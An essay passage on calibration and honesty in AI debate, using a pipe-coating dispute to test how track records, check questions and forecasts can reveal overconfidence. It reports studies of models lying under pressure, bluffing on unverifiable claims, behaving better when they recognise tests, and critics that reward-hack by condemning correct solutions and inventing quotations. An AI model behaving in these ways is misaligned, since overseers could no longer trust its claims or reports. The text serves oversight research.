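- **The test rarely rejects a forecaster who states the true probabilities.** Organisers could give this up and accept that they will sometimes fail an honest debater. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester with prior beliefs about how the outcomes arise can usually tell informed experts from uninformed ones, but rejects informed experts in some cases.
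- **The test uses only the forecasts the expert actually made.** Tests that can't be fooled do exist, but they need the expert's complete theory, including what the expert would have forecast after events that never happened. People can rarely write all this down. Organisers could get it from an AI debater by running copies of the same fixed model on invented histories.
- **The expert knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose each possible test.** Foster and Vohra argue that secrecy doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy passes every sound test at once, so secrecy does help if the debater can't guess the odds.

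Another remedy is to restrict the kinds of theory an expert may hold. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, design a test for processes that an observer can learn from data. The expert has to name a date by which they will know enough to predict future frequencies sharply. Informed experts pass, and uninformed ones can't manipulate the test.

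The theorems are less alarming for debate than they sound, because their strategies respond to earlier outcomes, as the running total does, and the check-question protocol can withhold outcomes from the debaters until a series is over. A debater that never learns the outcomes can't use them to adjust its forecasts, though it can still state a base rate it knows. The theorems also don't show that an ignorant debater can get a good Brier score. On independent fair coin tosses, for example, nobody can expect a score better than 0.25. This is why Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. Whether 0.25 is a good score depends on how hard the questions are, so the organisers need something to compare it with. In a debate, they can use the score of the other debater, who answers the same questions.

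### Testing two debaters against each other

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a "cross-calibration" test, which groups questions by the pair of forecasts two experts give and checks each expert's forecasts against the outcomes for every pair that keeps recurring. If one expert puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and the other at 30%, the true frequency on such occasions can't match both.

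An expert who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the other expert does. If one expert knows them, an expert who doesn't will fail for all but a small set of possible processes. "Small" is meant here in the topological sense, which does not imply improbable. If neither expert knows the true probabilities, a stricter version of the test fails at least one of them, except on a similarly small set of outcomes. However, the stricter version can also fail some experts who do know the probabilities.

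Sorting claims by pairs of confidence bands, one from each debater, takes a lot of data. Five bands for each debater make 25 pairs, so checking 33 claims in every pair would take 825 checked claims. Feinberg and Stewart show that an uninformed expert facing an informed one will fail the test in finite time, but that time may have no fixed limit.

*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses the likelihood ratio instead. For each expert, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that expert gave to what happened, then favours the expert with the larger product. If one expert knows the truth, this test does have a fixed time limit, in that an uninformed rival is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods.

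Suppose the honest debater gives a probability of 65% on each of a series of questions like the pipe coating one, and 65% is correct. The rival's figure determines how quickly the test favours the honest debater.

| Rival's probability of cracking | Evidence per claim (nats) | Claims needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.35 | 1 or 2 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.046 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.005 | about 570 |

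The dishonest debater that says 99% against cracking would lose almost at once, because a single cracked coating favours its opponent by 65 to 1. A rival that says 60% is very hard to distinguish from the honest debater, but following its advice would do the city less harm.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) sets out conditions for a fair test that ranks two forecasters. Roughly, the test should ignore who the forecasters are, be unlikely to rank a correct forecaster below the other, and give each forecaster some chance of winning if events occur that they thought more likely than the other did. The paper proves that the likelihood ratio is essentially the only test that meets these conditions, and that it ranks the forecasters correctly within a fixed time if their forecasts differ enough.

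Canetti and colleagues (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, find a similar benefit in machine learning when a learner gets help from competing provers that may be dishonest. With a single prover, the learner would need to look up the true answer at almost every point to get the same results.

Theorists use the minimax argument to explain why a second expert helps. A lone forecaster can fool a test because any random way of choosing the true probabilities amounts to another set of probabilities, which the forecaster could have announced. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this argument fails when a rival knows which probabilities were chosen.

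Two debaters fit these models in that both can give probabilities for the same questions, but it is much less safe to assume, as the models do, that one of them knows the true probabilities. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin, which one forecaster says has a 60% chance of landing heads and another says has a 10% chance. After five heads in ten tosses, the likelihood ratio favours the first by 135 to 1, although both are wrong. A judge who learns that one debater has beaten the other should therefore still check whether the winner's 90% claims come true 90% of the time.

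Feinberg and Stewart also assume that the experts can't coordinate their random choices. Otherwise, two ignorant experts could act as a single expert and both pass. Debaters who gain from each other's losses have little reason to cooperate, but two copies of one model might make similar choices without trying to.

A debater that plans to lie only once can get past either test. An uninformed expert can pass the likelihood test despite a limited number of forecasts that are far from the truth, and cross-calibration only checks pairs of forecasts that keep recurring.

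## Whether calibration on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

All these tests score a debater on questions whose answers someone eventually learns. The city official needs to know what a debater's 99% means for a coating that nobody can inspect for ten years. A good record could mislead the official in two ways. The debater may be candid but worse at judging its own reliability on ageing materials than on the check questions. Or it may deliberately overstate weak evidence because it expects no check. More varied check questions should reduce the first problem, but they won't help with the second if the debater can tell which questions are checks.

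### Moving to a new subject

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. An error of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points on average.

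Training can bring this error close to zero on the kind of question a model practises. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with the reward

Reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibrated model that is right with probability p earns p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. After training on questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model had a calibration error of 0.03 on similar questions, compared with 0.37 for a model that earned rewards only for correct answers. On six other tests, the errors averaged 0.21 and 0.46. The training still helped on new subjects, but confidence that had been three points off was now 21 points off.

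Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models on maths problems with numerical answers and asked for a confidence figure before and after the model worked on each problem. The table shows the figure given after the work, for the larger of their two models.

| Test questions | Share right after training | Calibration error before training | Calibration error after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
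| Maths like the training problems | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| Graduate-level science | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| Trivia | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| Obscure facts | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Calibration carried over almost perfectly to the science questions, although the model got far more of them wrong. The model was poorly calibrated on the obscure facts, where it was right one time in twenty but its average confidence may have been as high as 45%. A judge who had seen only the maths record would have had no warning of this.

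Training that improves calibration on some subjects can worsen it on others. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) reports that training GPT-4.1-mini on academic, maths and trivia questions cut its calibration error on those subjects from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. The error also fell in medicine (from 0.23 to 0.18) and law (from 0.33 to 0.20), but it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on questions about common misconceptions.

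Resolution held up better. After training, the model was more likely to give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in all three new subjects. On the misconceptions, the chance rose from 67% to 73%. The model had learned something about which answers were more likely to be wrong, but not how likely. A judge could still use such a debater's confidence to rank its claims, even when the stated probabilities were inaccurate.

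Similarity between subjects seems to matter a good deal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that corrections to a model's confidence carried over best between tasks that called for similar thinking. A correction fitted to seven varied sets of questions also gave the best calibration on an eighth set not used in the fitting. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that its training method kept its advantage over rival methods when models moved between maths and code. By contrast, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from moving confidence signals between factual recall, logic and maths. For the pipe coating, I would therefore trust a record built from several kinds of engineering forecast more than a longer one built from trivia.

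Organisers can't assume that newer models are well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

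### Moving to harder questions

Difficulty affects calibration more predictably. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, like people, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A simple explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers told models a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The models guessed the age at death and stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables gave the true probability. The models stated 80.5% on average for the 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%, and 34.2% for the one-year margin, where it was 9.6%.

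A judge who learned only from the easy version would therefore correct the hard one in the wrong direction. Correcting the easy version's stated confidence from 80.5% to 92.0% multiplies the odds by about 2.8. The same correction would raise the hard version's stated confidence from 34.2% to 59%, when the true figure is below 10%, so the judge would do better to leave the stated confidence alone.

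Each ten-point rise in difficulty added about 1.7 points of overconfidence in models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 7.3 points in the others. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Beyond Confidence* (2026) later found a similar shift when it estimated 12 models' expected success from their ratings of the effort that tasks required. On standard tasks, these estimates matched accuracy on average, but on hard tasks they were about 13 points too high, and every model's estimates shifted toward overestimation.

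Corrections learned on easier questions sometimes improve calibration on harder ones. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted to school maths problems improved calibration on a harder set, while corrections fitted to the harder set generally worsened it on the easier one. This is compatible with the life-expectancy result. If a model is overconfident on easy questions, lowering its confidence will usually help on hard ones too, though perhaps not enough. But if it is underconfident on easy questions, the correction will raise its confidence on the hard ones, where it most needs lowering.

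### How checking selects the questions

Organisers could avoid much of this trouble by making the check questions as hard as the real ones, but this is difficult because the check questions need known answers. Somebody has already settled any such question, often in a document that the debater has read. Automatic marking narrows the choice further. The maths problems that Finlay and colleagues used all had numerical answers, and came from a set limited to problems that a small model solved at most 70% of the time.

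Question writers also leave out disputed questions. The MASK benchmark, a test of honesty discussed below, excludes questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, because the test requires knowing which answers are false. This is sensible for a benchmark, but people turn to debate partly because they disagree about what the evidence shows. A debater could be well calibrated on questions with agreed answers and still not recognise when the evidence supports no firm conclusion.

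Checkable questions are a selected group, even though some are hard. The questions about obscure facts are examples, and a computer can check a proof of a very hard theorem. Cooke's tests on held-back questions don't remove this selection, because those questions also had known answers.

### Christiano's question about honesty

A debater's honesty could also fail to carry over, even when its knowledge does. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, asked in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. He suggested testing this with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Such a model must know a lot about what French sentences mean, but it might still explain them inaccurately in English.

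The experimenters would train a model to answer questions about French grammar and word definitions, then ask it about tone, such as whether an author sounds angry or sad. They would treat the questions about tone as uncheckable during training, and have bilingual speakers mark the answers afterwards. Because some kinds of question are harder than others, Christiano recommended comparing two models on the same kind of question, one trained on that kind and one not.

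He expected the simple version to fail. He thought it more promising to also train the model to give at least plausible answers about tone, since people can recognise an irrelevant answer without knowing the right one. The model would then have to either tell the truth or invent something convincing, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%. In the longer term, he worried that a model would learn to tell people what they want to hear, because this earns the same reward as honesty wherever people judge the answers correctly.

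Debate organisers could run a similar experiment. They could train one debater with calibration penalties on engineering, medicine and economics, and another with penalties on only the first two. They could then compare the debaters' calibration on economics questions whose answers the organisers had held back. If the second debater did much worse, its record in two subjects would be a poor guide to its calibration in a third.

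In an encouraging follow-up, *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. The researchers then gave it long tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted it, and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. A score combining both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0 to 0.98.

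This is evidence that honesty can carry over to very different tasks, since admitting a wrong answer in a quiz is unlike revealing a secret in a task lasting dozens of steps. But the goals came from written instructions, which may be easier for the model to report than aims it acquired in training. The model also did not become less willing to pursue the secret goals. The result also depended on the question asked, since direct questions about hidden objectives worked better than questions about harm.

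### Easy questions, impossible questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reached a more discouraging conclusion about getting true answers on tasks that people can't mark. They tested easy-to-hard methods, which learn from simple questions with known answers, and unsupervised methods, which use no answers and look for patterns such as a statement and its denial getting opposite verdicts. For the easy-to-hard approach, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder material.

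Both families of methods could pick up on the wrong feature. When the researchers indicated that another person agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A method meant to find what a debater believes could similarly find what the judge is likely to agree with.

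In the second challenge, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on mostly or only safe ones. The easy-to-hard probe did best because it never used those examples. It ranked a random pair correctly 87% of the time with the larger model, but only 67% with the smaller one.

The third challenge is closest to the pipe coating dispute. It mixes solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods distinguished right solutions from wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every method gave the opinions scores almost as extreme as those it gave the maths. High accuracy on answerable questions therefore did not indicate that a method could identify unanswerable ones.

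The researchers tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably. One combined easy-to-hard training with an unsupervised method, in the hope that each would rule out the other's mistakes. The other pooled many probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. Pooling sometimes helped, and one pooled method was the only method that favoured factual correctness over political leaning.

These experiments tested how well researchers can read a model's internal scores, not what probabilities a debater would state. An opinion also differs from a question about cracking, whose answer will eventually come out. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing sums with politics is unrealistic. Their warning about silent failure still applies to debate. A method that does well on every available test can fail on the real task without anyone noticing, because nobody has the answers to check it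 against.

### Knowing one thing and stating another

A check question can show only whether a claim is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Organisers can reward truthfulness directly, but they can't see a debater's beliefs, and rewarding true answers doesn't always produce an honest model.

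*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models say what they believe. It put models under pressure to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that would look better with a false claim in it. It then asked neutral questions about the same facts repeatedly to find out what the models consistently treated as true. The test counted a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 1,500 examples, the ten models in the published ranking lied between 27% and 63% of the time. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

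All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not describe current ones. The result still shows that a good record on neutral questions may not predict what a model will state when it has a reason to mislead. Winning a debate is such a reason, so it is important to collect the record from debates that the debater is trying to win.

Training can create the same gap when it rewards claims that nobody can verify. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to review computer programs. A model could call a program correct, which no amount of testing can confirm, and earn a fixed reward b. Or it could call the program buggy and supply an input that exposes the bug, earning r if the input worked. If it finds a working input with probability p, then on a buggy program honesty pays more when

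p × r > b

One coding model found a working input 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven sets of experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school maths, no model above its threshold ended up bluffing, but most of those well below it did. On the logic puzzles, a probe could still recover the right answer from inside a model that had stopped giving it. When the reward for the verifiable answer was too high, with p × r at three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

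In a debate, the judge's approval corresponds to b. If a debater wins as often with a confident, uncheckable story about chemical bonding as with a laboratory result that the judge can look up, training may teach it to tell such stories without hurting its record on checkable claims. Judges can counter this by giving less credit to claims that nobody could verify, though an honest debater sometimes has only such claims to offer.

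### When a debater recognises a test

Hidden check questions work only if they look like real ones. Evaluations since 2025 have generally found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they do. Ren and colleagues tried to keep models from recognizing the test by having people write the prompts, since placeholder names such as "ABC Company" can reveal a test.

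In the deterrence model, the necessary penalty is much larger when the debater can recognise check questions. Recognising them also makes its track record misleading. Suppose the claims a debater makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time when it thinks someone will check, and 50% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it recognises 80% of the check questions and mistakes 10% of the real ones for checks.

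| Questions | Share it treats as checks | Share of its 90% claims that are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check questions | 80% | 82% |
| Real questions | 10% | 54% |

The judge would learn to read this debater's 90% as 82%, but on the questions that matter, claims it makes with 90% confidence are right 54% of the time. More check questions of the same kind would make the judge more confident in the wrong figure. To find the problem, organisers need outcomes for some questions that the debater treated as real.

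### Questions whose answers arrive later

One way to get such outcomes is to ask the debater to forecast things that nobody knows yet. It can't have memorised the answers, and the questions need no disguise because they are real questions on the day of the debate.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran a test of this kind in mathematics. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with its estimate for each. Over the next three weeks, the model tried to settle them. Its estimates for the 87 conjectures that proved suitable implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

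The model's confidence still helped predict which conjectures it would settle. It settled four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. As in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the ranking by confidence was more useful than the probabilities themselves. Some of the overconfidence probably came from the design, because a model that lists only the problems it rates as promising will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Predicting one's own success is also a different task from predicting how a pipe will age.

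The study shows that such questions take a lot of work. The researchers dropped 13 of the 100 conjectures, eight because someone had already settled them and five because they were badly worded. For two of those five, the model had found an answer that fitted the wording but not the intended meaning.

A track record built from forecasts also mostly covers the near future. A debater could be well calibrated about the next six months of laboratory results and badly wrong about year ten, when the coating may fail in a way that no early sample shows. If the organisers retrain the debater every few months, many outcomes will be known only after the version that made the forecast has been replaced. Some disputes are never resolved, such as whether a different coating would have lasted longer in the same pipe.

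### Settling a random few of the real questions

Organisers could instead draw their checks from the questions people actually bring. After each series of debates, they would pick some at random and pay to find the answers. The checks would then match the real questions in subject and difficulty, and the debater couldn't tell during a debate whether its question would be checked.

*K-Bench* (2026) tested models on real requests from scientists and found that they overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with almost equal overall scores had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%, so general ability was a poor guide to how often a model overclaimed.

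Some of the chosen questions will still be impossible to settle. Suppose the organisers settle 70% of their sample, and 85% of the debater's 90% claims in that group prove true. Its overall rate could then be anywhere from about 60%, if it was wrong on all the unsettled questions, to about 90%, if it was right on all of them. The organisers should report that range instead of dropping the unsettled cases, which are likely to be most like the pipe coating.

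Expert verification is also slow. If an expert needs two weeks to check each answer, the 33 checks needed to detect a 15-point exaggeration would take one expert well over a year. The city could divide the work by sharing records with other cities that use the same version of the debater.

Experts' own mistakes limit what they can verify. If an expert is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the debater, a debater whose 99% claims really are true 99% of the time will appear to be right only 94% of the time, and the organisers would wrongly conclude that it exaggerates. If the expert and the debater share a mistaken belief, the debater's record will look too good. Using several experts who work separately and don't see the debate would reduce both problems. They could repeat the laboratory tests on the coating and catch an invented result, but they could not observe the coating's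 tenth year any better than the debaters could.

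## Whose record counts when debaters are copies or are assigned a side

The honest and dishonest debaters in the pipe coating dispute have so far had separate track records, but AI debaters often share one because they are copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself, and later training experiments have done the same. In many experiments, the organisers also decide which copy has to defend the wrong answer.

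### Two copies with one record

Suppose check questions show that a model states 99% confidence in 90% of the debates where it defends the right answer and in 60% of those where it defends the wrong one. Two copies of it debate the pipe coating, and the city official starts out thinking the two answers are equally likely. Both copies say 99%. The chance that both would say so is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, whichever copy is right, so by Bayes' rule the official should still be at 50%.

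The record becomes useful when the copies state different figures. Suppose it shows that the model says 99% in 90% of debates when it argues the right side, and in 60% when it argues the wrong side. If only the first copy says 99%, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.4 if the first copy is right and 0.6 × 0.1 if it is wrong, so even odds become 6 to 1 in its favour. If the model said 99% equally often on either side, the odds would stay even and the judge should ignore the figure. The judge can therefore use a shared record to decide how much to discount a stated confidence, but not to determine which copy is honest today.

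Two different models can have different records. Suppose model X states 99% confidence in 50% of the debates where it is right and 5% of those where it is wrong, while model Y does so in 90% of the debates where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. Even if both state 99%, the official learns something, because that figure is stronger evidence of being right when it comes from X.

| Who is debating | Who says 99% | Chance of this if the first debater is right | Chance if the second is right | Belief that the first is right |
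| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies | Both | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Two copies | Only the first | 36% | 6% | 86% |
| Model X against model Y | Both | 40% | 4.5% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that each debater's figure depends only on whether its own answer is right.

When two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so half the answers in their shared record are true however much the model knows. If both always say 99%, their 99% claims will come true half the time. Organisers can learn more from the supporting claims, such as how long a laboratory test ran, because both copies can get those right.

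Opposing debaters make overconfidence easier to spot. Their probabilities for two opposite answers should add up to 100%, but in the pipe coating dispute they add up to 164%. Ten years before anyone learns the outcome, the extra 64 points show that at least one debater has overstated its probability, but not which one.

Using different models would give the judge more information, though their stated confidence may be hard to interpret. In *CRAwDAD*, two different reasoning models debated, and neither ever stated less than 60% confidence. Both seemed to avoid figures between 65% and 80%. Organisers could build a track record from such figures quickly, since most claims would fall into a few bands, but the record would only crudely separate strong claims from weak ones.

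### An advocate's confidence

Assigning sides adds luck to a debater's record. Suppose two different models debate 20 check questions, with a coin toss deciding who defends which answer, and both always say they are 90% confident. If one is assigned the right answer 13 times, the other is assigned it seven times. Their recorded accuracy is then 65% and 35%, although they behaved identically. A split at least that uneven happens about one time in four.

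Organisers can remove the luck of side assignment by running each question twice with the sides swapped, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did when it compared versions of a debater. But each debater is then right exactly half the time, so its accuracy doesn't measure its knowledge. The useful part of the record is the difference between its confidence when it is right and when it is wrong.

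Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made a similar split when they rated how persuasive debaters were in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They treated each model as two players, one defending right answers and the other wrong ones, and found that every model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer. Organisers could split a record of stated confidence the same way, which would give the 90% and 60% in the first example.

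People who have to argue for a side tend to become convinced of it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assign sides at random. Debaters grew more confident in their assigned position and shifted their factual beliefs towards it. The effect persisted after an hour of argument and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accuracy. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, found that law students in mock court cases overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had drawn. Writing instructors also tended to judge the more overconfident students to be worse advocates.

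A human advocate's overconfidence can therefore be sincere. Language models may have a related problem, because a debater sees its own earlier speeches. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model's confidence in its first answer depended heavily on whether it could see that answer. When it could see the answer and received advice that agreed, its confidence was mostly above 90%. When the answer was hidden and the advice disagreed, the model was very sensitive to the advice unless its initial confidence was above a certain level, in which case it tended to keep its answer.

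Organisers could ask each debater for a probability before assigning its side, and score it. A debater that hasn't yet been given an answer to defend has little to gain from skewing its estimate either way, so even a small penalty based on the Brier score should encourage an honest one. The judge would see what the model estimated before it was assigned a side. A hostile debater trying to steer the city towards a particular answer, whichever side it draws, could still skew its estimate.

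### When both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models debated six policy questions. In each debate, both models were assigned a side and gave three speeches. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models and 60 in each of three versions where a model faced a copy of itself.

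| Debaters | Average bet after the first speech | Average bet after the last speech | Debates where both ended above 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, able to see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

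Models facing a different model started out too confident and grew more confident after seeing the other side's arguments. Confidence rose even among models told their chance of winning was 50%. Prompting models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to about three percentage points. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. College debaters in earlier research were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

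AI judges gave the win to the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, although the judges often disagreed with one another. If that figure is right, a debater that gives itself a 73% chance of winning is nearly calibrated when it opposes the motion and more than 40 points overconfident when it supports it. A track record that didn't separate the sides would average these two errors.

A forecast of winning also differs from a forecast of being right. Organisers can score a forecast of winning after every debate without check questions, because the judge's verdict is available immediately. But a debater could be perfectly calibrated about its chance of fooling the city official, so good calibration about winning doesn't show good calibration about being right.

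Showing the judge debaters' forecasts of their own chances of winning makes the problem worse. In the discussion of *Open consultancy*, an essay on letting AI systems choose which answer to defend, a researcher who had run debate experiments suggested doing this. If the judge tends to side with whichever debater predicts an 80% chance of winning, the prediction itself makes that debater more likely to win. The record should therefore score the probability that the answer is right, and organisers should explicitly ask debaters for that probability.

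### Letting the debater choose its answer

A debater's record is better evidence of what it knows when it chooses its own side than when it is assigned one. Kenton and colleagues tested this arrangement in "open debate", where one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly and its opponent has to defend the other. Each question had two possible answers, so the opponent is right exactly when the chooser is wrong, and their pooled accuracy is 50% however accurate the chooser is.

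| Type of question | Chooser right | Opponent right | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a text the judge can't read | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Knowledge and reasoning, with no hidden text | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| With images | 71% | 29% | 50% |

If a chooser says 85% on the second type, its record will look well calibrated. Its opponent would be far too confident if it gave the same figure, even if it is a copy of the same model. Organisers therefore need a separate record for each role.

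A good record could also make the judge careless. A judge who always follows the chooser on the second type of question will be right 84% of the time without reading the debate, but will accept all its mistakes. In the study, when a single adviser chose its own answer and nobody argued back, wrong choices usually misled the judges. Adding an opponent helped judges catch many more wrong choices, but also led them to reject some right ones. The researchers reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer, so the results don't show how a model trained to win would choose.

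The case for free choice in *Open consultancy* depends on that training. If true answers are usually easier to defend, a model rewarded for convincing the judge will learn to choose them, even if telling the truth isn't one of its goals. In the essay's example, each argument's persuasiveness varies a lot at random, so the judge in a debate often prefers the worse side. But a model that has to choose a side in advance does best by always picking the one that is more persuasive on average.

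One critic replied that a lone adviser could make a plausible case to a non-expert that the square root of 3 is rational, and an equally plausible case that it isn't. The model's choice of answer would then be no evidence of which is right. Check questions can help settle whether the choice is informative in a given subject, because they show how often the answer that is easiest for a model to defend is right.

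When debaters choose their own positions, they sometimes choose the same one and have nothing to debate. Carro and colleagues assigned positions partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise give the same answer in different words.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it, so neither is forced to argue for a side and both can win. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of five debater-judge pairs, where judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself once the critic had spoken.

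A track record suits this format well because the critic gives its own verdict when it agrees or disagrees, so luck in assigning sides doesn't distort the record. Before relying on the critic, organisers could use check questions to find out whether it is better than the judge.

### A critic with no penalty for false alarms

In a training experiment from July 2026, one copy of a model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another copy criticised them, and a smaller model judged whether each solution was right. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and no penalty for making a baseless objection.

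The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right. In the longer version of the debate, where it also had the last word, it learned to agree at first that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, though the proposer's accuracy kept rising. A stronger judge did the same, but more slowly. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

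*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, found related behaviour a month later. In early tests, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. But when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for getting those solutions rejected.

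Showing the judge the critic's record would have penalized the critic only if the judge used it. A critic that condemns every solution gives the judge no information, and its record would show that. A judge who understood the record would ignore the critic and decide alone, so the critic would gain nothing from harshness. But the July judge was a small model, easily swayed by strong language, and it might have been swayed even with the record in front of it.

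Putting the record into the critic's reward doesn't depend on the judge. Suppose a harsh critique raises the chance that the judge rejects a correct solution from 20% to 60%, so the critic gains 0.4. The critic also has to state the probability that the solution is wrong, and on check questions the organisers subtract λ times the squared error from its reward. If the critic can tell that the solution is right, claiming a 99% chance that it is wrong adds about 0.98 × λ to the penalty. If every question is a check, a λ above 0.41 removes the incentive to make that claim. If one question in ten is a check, λ has to be above 4.1.

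The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that a critic could learn from such a penalty. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. Scoring the critic's own probability is closer to the classification task.

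*MADA-RL* (2026) also rewards the critic for correctness relative to the models whose answers it reviews. This part of the reward is twice the difference between the critic's correctness score and those models' average accuracy on the question. If those models were right 70% of the time, a critic that scores 1 for a right answer gains 0.6, and one that scores 0 for a wrong answer loses 1.4. The comparison discourages a critic from overturning answers that were mostly right, but it doesn't include stated confidence.

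A penalty in training also works when the debaters are identical, because the organisers can penalise a particular overconfident statement without knowing which copy is honest in general. In the Google DeepMind setup, training in either role changed the parameters that both roles shared.

Some bad critiques would still go unpenalised. The Google DeepMind critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording in a problem, such as whether numbers had to be real. Such a complaint can be accurate but irrelevant to whether the answer is right, so organisers have to score the critic's probability for the final answer as well as its supporting claims. They also have to score the last turn, because otherwise a critic could give an honest probability at the start and reverse it at the end.

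### Records that go out of date

Every training step changes the debater, so its record gradually stops describing the current model. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

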